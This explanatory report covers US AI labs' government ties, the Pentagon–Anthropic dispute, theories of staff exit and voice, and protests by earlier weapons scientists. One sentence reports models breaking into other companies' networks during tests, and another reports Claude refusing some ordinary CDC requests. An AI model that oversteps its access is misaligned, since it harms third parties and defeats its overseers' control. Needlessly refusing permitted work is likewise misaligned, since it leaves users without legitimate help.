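# How staff departures, protest and security vetting shape safety culture at AI labs that work with governments

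## What ties an AI lab to a government, and what is a safety culture?

AI labs are companies that train large, general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini and xAI makes Grok. A lab is government-entangled if its work depends on a state, or takes direction from one, through contracts, classified deployments, legal orders or staff screening. All four companies fit that description in the United States. Some of their employees have protested against military work, some have resigned or gone to rivals, and some must pass government vetting to do their jobs. Protests, departures and vetting may change a lab's safety culture, meaning the shared habits, as distinct from written policies, that determine whether people in the organisation notice dangers, report them and get someone to act on them.

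### Forms of entanglement

Most ties begin with a contract. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The official announcements gave few details. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) gives a fuller account, based on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They also agreed to brief officials on how their models performed and what future ones might do, to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and to run tabletop exercises with military staff. In exchange they could receive briefings on military operations and threats.

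One item in the contracts commits the labs to supplying "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting the dangers that their own products might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that the public needed independent assessment instead. The arrangement does give people who study a model's hazards an audience in government, though whether officials hear unwelcome findings depends on what the company lets those people say.

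Classified deployment puts a model on networks that only people with a security clearance can use. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements for this with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). A lab may see very little of what its model does on military systems, and it cannot learn from accidents it never hears about. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts to Claude and cannot alter the model or shut it down after installation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to The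 Intercept.

A government can also compel a lab, or threaten to. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, lets the president direct private industry in the name of national defence. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make labs hand over information about the safety of their models. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain Claude without usage limits. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) discusses both cases. Hegseth's demand was much larger, because forcing a company to supply a product is much closer to nationalisation than making it share test results.

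Government review of new models is a more recent tie. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, national security agencies measure the hacking abilities of AI models against a classified benchmark. Developers take part voluntarily. If a model crosses the secret threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks for up to 30 days' access before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. Liu also points out that the government has published no criteria for choosing the partners. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that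 by August the White House and the companies were working on further secret safety measures. An engineer without a clearance may be unable to compare a classified finding about a model with her own results.

Personnel screening follows from the other ties. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to embed engineers with the military, including at combatant commands. Anyone who handles classified material there needs a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation and can withdraw. The government also vets companies, and Anthropic waited 18 months for its own Top Secret clearance. Export controls, on which the US government issued an order in June 2026, add screening by nationality, because showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export.

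### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's fairly permissive usage policy for military customers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon granted the company its clearance with those limits in place. In the autumn of 2025, the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, which became known as its red lines.

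Hegseth soon extended the demand to every contract for AI services. On 9 January 2026, he issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into these contracts. Such a clause lets a government use a model for any lawful purpose, without further limits from the developer.

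Amodei defended the red lines on different grounds. He argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI can now combine location records, browsing history and social contacts, each innocuous alone, into a picture of any citizen's life, and that existing laws date from before anyone could do this at scale.

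The government's answer was mostly about who decides how the military uses AI. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it, according to the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy. The Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also denied that the department wanted what Anthropic feared. He said in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, a contractual ban would add little except a private company's power to interpret it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, gave an example in a court declaration, stating that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to telephone them in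 real time for an exception to a red line. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) defended the buyer's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a military that depends on a system faces operational uncertainty if the vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses".

That is a serious argument about democratic control of the armed forces, but it supports buying from another supplier much more than it supports a penalty. The Pentagon was free to switch suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so.

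Hegseth nevertheless ended the meeting by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and other federal agencies, or invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. He refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI concluded its own classified agreement that day, while employees of OpenAI and Google were signing letters supporting Anthropic.

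The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on 3 March. Such a designation keeps a company's products out of defence work, under a law Congress wrote to guard against sabotage by an "adversary". Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, a September 2025 order against Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording: "I think we are very close here."

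Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a hearing and exceeded its powers under the defence procurement statute. By then the government's lawyers had retreated from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. They still argued that the government had lost "trust" in Anthropic because of the company's hostility in the press.

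In the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform national-security tasks, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The court had refused in April to suspend the designation, citing the active military conflict. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

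The lack of a back door does not fully answer that fear, because Anthropic trains each new Claude and could in principle train it to refuse tasks. Testing might answer it. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate every new model before use, and that the government never explained in its record why such tests would fall short. The Washington ruling is awkward for people who work at labs. Much of the work of safety and policy teams is deciding what a model should refuse, and if a government may act on fears about a model's design, it can treat those teams' known opinions as a defect in the product.

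Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarised Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. For now, one designation is unlawful, but the other stands and is enough for the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems.

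In practice, the Pentagon has already mostly stopped using Anthropic. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved to other vendors and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Small defence firms also gained. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, interviewed the head of EdgeRunner AI, which had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract and signed it within weeks of the dispute becoming public. Through Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon lost a supplier and some months of work but kept its access to frontier AI.

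### What a safety culture looks like

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts, used it in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. In 1991 the group defined it roughly as the attitudes and characteristics of organisations and individuals that give safety issues the attention they deserve. The psychologist James Reason later treated reporting as central to safety culture. People close to the work usually see trouble first, and they keep quiet if they expect to be punished for an honest mistake or ignored.

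Written procedures are weak evidence of a safety culture. NASA had many in January 1986, when engineers at its contractor Morton Thiokol advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. NASA officials objected, the contractor's managers withdrew the advice, and the shuttle broke apart the next day with seven people aboard. The engineers had reported the danger, but the people with the power to stop the launch let it go ahead.

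Four signs of a safety culture are visible from outside a lab, at least some of the time:

- Staff raise concerns. Employees report dangers inside the company, preferably under their own names and before anything has gone wrong.
- Managers answer them. Someone able to change the decision either changes it or gives a reason that the person who complained can examine.
- Commitments hold under pressure. The company keeps a published limit or a promised test when a customer, a rival or a government makes that expensive.
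- Safety staff have authority. They can delay or stop a release or a deployment, and they still have that power after using it.

Each of these signs can mislead. Staff at a quiet lab may have little to complain about or may be afraid to speak, and a stream of open letters may mean that staff are used to speaking freely or that every internal channel has failed. The Anthropic dispute is unusually good evidence about commitments, because the company kept its two red lines while facing cancelled contracts that it valued in the hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But it had given up most of its other restrictions a few months earlier, in negotiations that outsiders could not see.

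### Safety and limits on use

In the narrow sense, "safety" concerns accidents and misaligned models. An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as a system picking out the wrong building as a target. A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developers and users want. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported such problems in 2026, disclosing that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. The companies' red lines are limits on use, which address a different problem, where the model does exactly what the customer asks and the company objects to the request.

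A rough way to distinguish these objections is to ask whether a more reliable model would remove them. On Amodei's stated reasoning, it largely would for autonomous weapons. It would make mass surveillance worse, because the model would be better at surveillance. Anthropic also had a reliability concern about surveillance, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but its main complaint was about power and law. The difference also affects who ought to decide. Engineers who built a model have special knowledge of how it fails, but no comparable expertise in what a state may do to its citizens or its enemies. Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon's plans, told The Intercept that it worried her to see private corporations making wartime determinations that belong to states.

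Some disputes involve both. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concerns a contract document that describes models with "minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer confirmed it as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it rejected the wording but acknowledges that the Pentagon proposed it in a draft. A refusal can enforce an ethical limit or stop a dangerous error, but it can also be a nuisance. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. A lower refusal rate therefore does not by itself show that a lab has become careless.

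Staff protests at AI labs have often been about limits on how the technology is used, so they are uncertain evidence of how well a lab prevents accidents. A nuclear weapons laboratory can handle plutonium with great care while building bombs, and a company that refuses all military work may still ignore an engineer who warns that its next model is not ready.

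## How can people leaving or moving change a lab's norms?

Employees who object to a decision can argue against it, threaten to resign, leave, or take their working habits to another employer. Each response can change a lab's norms, but one can make another less effective. A resignation may put pressure on management, but it also leaves one fewer critic inside the company.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers or members can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong, but often not what it is. People who stay and object can explain the problem, though objecting takes effort and may achieve nothing.

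Hirschman wanted to explain why Nigeria's state railway stayed inefficient even though competition from lorries for freight should have forced it to improve. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained most effectively, were the first to switch to lorries. Easy exit therefore weakened voice, the pressure customers exert by complaining. The railway could afford to lose these customers because the state covered its losses.

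Something similar could happen at an AI lab, because the people who best understand a hazard are often the people rivals most want to hire. If they leave at the first serious disagreement, the lab loses the people most likely to notice the next problem and to be believed about it. Hirschman argued that voice works best when people can leave but hesitate to, because managers take a complaint more seriously if they know the person could go elsewhere. Loyalty, his third term, makes people hesitate, but it has its own risks. Some of President Lyndon Johnson's officials opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts, and Hirschman described how such people could become official dissenters, whose objections everyone expected and could therefore discount.

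He also noticed that an organisation's actions can still affect people who have left it. A researcher who resigns over a dangerous model still has to live with the consequences if the lab releases it. This is a legitimate reason to stay at a deteriorating lab if staying prevents something worse. But it can also justify staying indefinitely, because staying seems more important as the lab gets worse.

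Hirschman's theory predicts that after a wave of departures, a lab's remaining staff will raise fewer concerns, and raise them less effectively. Most statistical tests of the theory concern customers. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) presents a model in which customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets, where they have few alternatives, and tests it on tweets to major US airlines. Complaints rose when service got worse, especially where one airline ran a large share of the flights. But *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* (Beard, Macher and Mayo) shows that in theory the relationship between complaints and market concentration could be positive or negative. Employees also differ from airline passengers because they may risk their salaries by complaining.

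The prediction would fail if departures made the remaining staff more outspoken. Hirschman later described such a case in a 1993 essay, where he argued that the flight of East Germans to the West in 1989 had helped to set off mass protests among people who meant to stay. A well-known researcher's resignation might likewise alert colleagues to a problem. Establishing what happened to voice at a lab therefore requires knowing how many people left, whether those who stayed objected more or less often afterwards, and whether managers answered them.

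### How organisations become uniform

Hirschman was mainly interested in how organisations recover from decline, while the psychologist Benjamin Schneider asked why the people in an organisation come to resemble each other. Schneider (1982), in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, argued that people choose workplaces that suit them and leave those that do not. Over time, this makes each workplace relatively homogeneous, and its character comes from the people in it more than from anyone's design. The theory later became known as attraction-selection-attrition, because certain people apply, the organisation hires those who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave.

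On this account, a lab's norms could change without anyone rewriting a policy or firing or silencing employees. If a lab takes on military work, people who dislike that work stop applying, interviewers come to prefer candidates who are comfortable with it, and uncomfortable employees gradually leave. The same process could make a lab that refuses military work more uniformly opposed to it. Either way, an organisation in which everyone agrees can settle into a narrow niche and decline. The theory's remedy is to recruit and keep some people who do not accept the prevailing norms.

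The evidence for the theory is mixed. Schneider, Smith and colleagues, in *Personality and organizations*, examined about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that managers' personalities differed significantly from one organisation to another. That fits the theory, but a sample this large can make a small difference statistically significant, and a comparison of organisations does not establish that any of them grew more uniform over time. Two other studies tested individual steps in the process:

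- Attraction: Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1989), in *Do People Make the Place?*, gave participants job offers from two organisations and asked them to accept one. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured, which is only weak support.
- Attrition: *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* reports no relationship between similarity of personality and people leaving the organisation.

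All three studies measured personality or psychological needs, and people with similar temperaments may still disagree about weapons or model releases. A direct test at an AI lab would compare the views of people who leave, stay and join. Selection could not explain a change in the lab's norms if all three groups held the same views, or if the same people worked there throughout.

Schneider's argument also makes surveys harder to interpret. If employees at one lab worry more about safety than employees at another, a single survey cannot show whether the first lab taught them to worry or worried people chose to work there.

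### A worked example of selection

A simple model with hypothetical numbers can show how fast this could happen. In the model, a lab has 1,000 employees, 300 of whom would object to a particular risky decision. Each year, 20% of the objectors and 8% of the other employees leave, and the lab replaces everyone who leaves.

Let O be the number of objectors this year and r the share of objectors among new recruits. The number of people who leave is:

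0.20 × O + 0.08 × (1,000 − O) = 80 + 0.12 × O

Next year's objectors are the 80% who stayed plus those among the recruits:

O next year = 0.80 × O + r × (80 + 0.12 × O)

In the first year 60 objectors and 56 others leave, so the lab hires 116 people. If 15% of them are objectors, the total becomes 240 + 17.4, or about 257. The number stops falling when the objectors who join exactly replace those who leave. Setting next year's number equal to this year's gives the level at which it settles:

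O in the long run = 80 × r ÷ (0.20 − 0.12 × r)

| Objectors among recruits | Start | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 300 | 257 | 152 | 97 | 66 |
| 30% | 300 | 275 | 209 | 172 | 146 |

In the second row, the lab recruits objectors in the same proportion it started with, but their number still falls by more than half, only because they leave faster. To keep the number at 300, about 52% of recruits would have to be objectors, since the lab must replace 60 of them among 116 hires. An outsider watching only the first year might see little wrong, because 257 or 275 objectors would still be there.

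A single burst of resignations does much less damage than a lasting difference in departure rates. If objectors went back to leaving at 8% after the first year, and 30% of recruits were still objectors, their number would climb slowly from 275 back towards 300. Growth makes the objectors' share fall faster. If the same lab doubled to 2,000 people in the first year and 15% of its recruits were objectors, it would have about 407 objectors, up from 300, but their share would drop from 30% to about 20%.

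The model treats people's views as fixed, so it leaves out persuasion. In practice, recruits pick up opinions from colleagues and some objectors change their minds. The model also gives every objector equal weight, so it doesn't account for Hirschman's point about ability. Losing 60 objectors could matter much more if they include the few whom managers listen to.

### Bargaining power

Staff can also change a decision without anyone leaving, if managers believe that enough of them would leave. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) applies research on labour bargaining to AI researchers. In that research, bargaining power is a side's ability to harm the other if they fail to agree, while avoiding or withstanding harm itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had made the same point in 2019, when he advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply.

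Belfield attributes the early successes of AI activism partly to the scarcity of skilled researchers and partly to a shared culture. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, and a lab cannot run with very few staff. Companies that sell to the public are also more vulnerable to bad publicity than companies with a few large clients. Threats to leave were fairly credible too. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally. But few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say in public, even after leaving.

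A simple condition captures the argument. Management that wants a contract will nevertheless give it up if:

expected cost of departures > value of the contract + penalty for refusing it

The expected cost of departures is each employee's added chance of leaving if the company signs the contract, multiplied by the cost to the company of losing that employee, and summed over all employees. The contract's value is the profit it brings, including profit from any later business it leads to, not its headline price.

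Suppose, again for illustration, that 600 engineers sign a letter against a contract. Signing takes little effort, so going ahead with the contract adds only 2 percentage points to each signer's chance of leaving. If replacing an engineer costs $500,000, the expected cost is 600 × 0.02 × $500,000, or $6 million. Going ahead also adds 40 percentage points to the chance of leaving for each of five other people, who lead the training of the company's next model. If losing one of them would delay the model enough to cost $50 million, the expected cost is 5 × 0.40 × $50 million, or $100 million. If the contract would bring in $50 million in profit and refusing it carries no penalty, the expected cost of losing the researchers is enough to make the contract unprofitable, while the expected cost of losing the engineers is not.

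Signatures may still matter more than this sum suggests. A letter shows managers who is unhappy and shows employees that others are unhappy too, which can make each of them more willing to leave. Ten people who leave together may also disrupt a lab more than ten who leave separately, particularly if they are the only people who understand a system.

The result changes if the government would penalize the company for refusing. A $100 million penalty would raise the right-hand side of the condition to $150 million, and management would sign even if it expected departures to cost $106 million. Google faced no comparable penalty when it gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that its staff objected to in 2018. Since the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, every lab has had to take such a penalty into account.

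Threats to leave are also less effective when rivals have accepted the same terms. An engineer who objects to military work gains little by moving to another lab that does it, and the alternatives, such as a university or a small company, may pay less and offer much less computing power. In the example, if the five researchers' extra chance of leaving fell from 40% to 10%, the expected cost of losing them would drop from $100 million to $25 million, and management would sign even without a penalty. By May 2026, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had all agreed to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Staff might regain some power by acting together across companies, so that any lab accepting the terms would have to expect departures.

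Belfield also described employees as possible veto players, whose agreement American AI companies needed before they could work widely with the military. That was reasonable in 2020, when managers and officials seemed unprepared for staff resistance, but it no longer fits. OpenAI signed its classified agreement on the day that some of its employees were publicly supporting Anthropic. Belfield had named several developments that could reduce employees' bargaining power, including a growing supply of trained people and a shift from research towards routine implementation. AI models that take over more of the engineering would have the same effect, by making individual engineers easier to replace. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) nevertheless repeats the case for workers' leverage, and Project Maven is still among its main examples.

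If bargaining power explains what labs do, managers should concede more often to people they cannot replace, and less often as replacements become easier to find or refusing a contract becomes more expensive. Evidence against this explanation would include concessions to easily replaced staff who had not threatened to leave, or a company that stood firm on a small contract while its most valuable researchers walked out over it. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is poor evidence either way, because the explanation applies only to managers who would otherwise want to sign, and Amodei gave his own reasons for the red lines.

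### Learning by hiring

People who leave one lab often join another. Economists have long recognised that knowledge spreads when people change jobs, and Kenneth Arrow made the point in a 1962 essay on the economics of invention. Management researchers call the benefit to the new employer "learning by hiring" and have studied it mostly through patents. Much useful knowledge is hard to write down. A published safety policy may require a test before release, but someone who has run such tests also knows which results to distrust and how long the work takes when a launch date is near.

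A practice moves to a new lab only if the newcomer knows it well, the lab gives them the time and authority to use it, and colleagues adopt it. A safety researcher who joins a team that cannot delay a release may change nothing, even if they know a great deal. Newcomers can also bring bad habits, such as treating a safety review as paperwork to finish after the decision.

The theory predicts that a lab's practices will grow more like those of the labs it hires from, starting in the teams the newcomers join. The theory would be wrong, or at least not needed to explain a practice, if the lab already followed that practice before the newcomers arrived, or if labs that made no such hires adopted it at the same time, perhaps because a new law required it. If a practice ended when the newcomer left, it was that person's habit rather than a norm of the lab.

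Learning by hiring also applies to the selection example. If the 60 objectors who leave in the first year all join one rival, concern about the risky decision grows there as it weakens at the lab they left. The industry could then have as many objectors as before, but sorted into different companies. If the companies that hire the objectors also turn down military contracts, the government will end up buying its models from the labs with the fewest people inclined to object.

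## What did scientists in earlier weapons programmes achieve by protesting, leaving or defecting?

Scientists who built nuclear and biological weapons in the twentieth century could object, leave or keep quiet, like other unhappy employees. But most of them worked for a government, which could classify what they knew, investigate them and imprison them. A common view is that nobody stopped a weapons programme by leaving it, but that some who left later helped bring about arms control. The second claim is harder to establish, because treaties have many causes and several of the best-known campaigners had not left early.

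### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, attracted many scientists who feared that Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945. On 1 June a government panel, the Interim Committee, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). When staff at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago heard this, seven of them formed a committee under the physicist James Franck and had written a reply by 11 June.

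*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued mainly from consequences. Scientists abroad already knew the basic physics, so secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most. Uranium was too widespread for one country to control. A bigger arsenal would not help much, since nuclear weapons favour whoever strikes first. The remaining option was an international agreement, which required the trust that a surprise attack on a city would destroy. The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations.

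They also told readers who thought an agreement was hopeless that, if an arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start and use the time to build up its lead. They guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The four scientists who advised the Interim Committee, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, rejected the proposal. They wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

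Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee who had helped to start the project in 1939, then tried to reach President Truman directly. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues signed the final version of 17 July. Szilard's first draft had opposed any use of the bomb.

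*Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) describes how Szilard's petition to President Truman about the use of the atomic bomb never reached him. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to the physicist Arthur Compton, who sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. Groves held it until August, and an assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret. At the Oak Ridge site, officers stopped people from circulating the petition because it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapon, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures. Most workers on the project could not have objected because they did not know they were making a bomb.

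Groves was looking for grounds to act against Szilard while the petition was still circulating. On 4 July he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser for information (Groves 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). He found nothing he could use. The other signers had less protection. Two undated lists in the government's files sort them into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates on which many lost or left their jobs. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, concludes from the contents of the lists that officials used them for retaliation, which is a reasonable inference. Few signers went on working on weapons after the war, because many could not get a security clearance and others still objected to the work.

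This is the selection process Schneider described, with the government doing part of the selecting. In November 1946 Groves went further and wrote to the chairman of the new Atomic Energy Commission, urging him to remove people Groves had cleared during the war despite doubts about their loyalty. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, thinks Szilard was probably among them. The letter came up again at the 1954 hearing that ended Oppenheimer's clearance.

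None of this changed how the United States used the bomb. In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck report, asked the army to declassify it for a campaign to put atomic energy under civilian control. The censors cut several passages, and *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that some of the cuts had no technical justification. In one deleted sentence, the scientists warned that other nations might come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany". Congress chose civilian control that year, but the report was one document in a large campaign, so its contribution is impossible to measure. The scientists could at least prove that they had raised the problem before Hiroshima.

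### Joseph Rotblat

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British team under James Chadwick. In the *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner that March at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked him, but he stayed. Towards the end of the year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave. In e-mails to a writer for The New York Review of Books shortly before he died in 2005, he confirmed that the news about Germany had made him decide to leave.

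The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded to Rotblat's request to leave by showing Chadwick a thick dossier. It alleged that Rotblat planned to return to England, join a flight to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had met someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule. He could disprove the rest from the dates in the file. The officer admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. A box containing all his papers disappeared on the train to New York, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

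Historians give a more complicated account of Rotblat's departure than he did. When he first published his own account in 1985, he warned readers that he had left out personal matters. According to Wellerstein, the biographer Andrew Brown argues that Rotblat was partly pushed out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to go home to Paris, and Chadwick could simplify matters by removing everyone from his team who was not British, including Rotblat, who had kept his Polish citizenship. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances far more complicated than Rotblat's "moralistic account", but "no less noble".

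In either version, Rotblat's departure had no visible effect at Los Alamos. His managers knew why he was leaving and hid the reason from the people most likely to act on it. He later collected his colleagues' reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war quickly, and others feared for their careers. He estimated that the majority had no scruples about the work. An open resignation might have moved a few of the doubters.

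Rotblat became an effective critic only after Hiroshima. He moved into medical physics and helped to organise the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and radioactive dust fell on a Japanese fishing boat. Rotblat used a Japanese scientist's analysis of the dust, and no secret information, to work out that most of the bomb's energy had come from fission. He published the result despite official opposition. He signed the 1955 manifesto against nuclear war by Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, and became the central organiser of the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

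### MIT in 1969

University scientists could protest far more openly. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held about $95 million in Defense Department contracts in 1967. Its Instrumentation Laboratory, founded by Charles Stark Draper, designed guidance systems for the Apollo moon missions and the navy's ballistic missiles.

Researchers and students at MIT planned to stop work for a day on 4 March 1969. Their main target was an anti-ballistic missile system, meant to shoot down incoming warheads, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Ignores Protest at M.I.T*. The organisers disagreed about methods. The Science Action Coordinating Committee, a mostly student group, wanted scientists to use their power as a counterweight to the military and its suppliers. Professors formed the Union of Concerned Scientists and persuaded the university to endorse a day of talks. Some of the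 professors listed as sponsors would have objected to a stoppage, according to minutes of a meeting of senior MIT administrators. A book review on the history website Bunk describes the day of talks as the most palatable form of protest the faculty could think of.

But by October, MIT's governing board had decided to refuse weapons contracts and favour civilian research on subjects such as cities. Draper retired because he opposed the policy. In The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969), he predicted that the shortage of civilian funding would drive some researchers to better-paid work elsewhere. Radical students also distrusted the policy. *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* (Sternhell, 1969) reported that they had obtained a memorandum by Draper's successor, Charles Miller, and said it proved that the promised conversion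 was a fraud. Miller strongly denied this.

About a year after the March protest, the university chose a simpler solution and announced that it would give up the laboratory, which became an independent non-profit company on 1 July 1973. In an anniversary history, Draper Laboratory (1998), as it is now called, lists the navy's ballistic missile programme among its successes. The protesters changed who owned the laboratory but did not end its weapons work. Separation may even have made that work easier, because the engineers no longer belonged to an institution full of critics. The same could happen in AI if staff who object to military work and staff who do it end up at different labs.

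### Sakharov's loss of clearance

Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, began by objecting from inside the programme. In 1967 he wrote to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in defence of imprisoned dissidents. According to *Sakharov*, the introduction to his memoir in Time, the minister in charge of the nuclear programme called him a good scientist but a muddleheaded politician, and Sakharov was demoted and lost almost half his pay.

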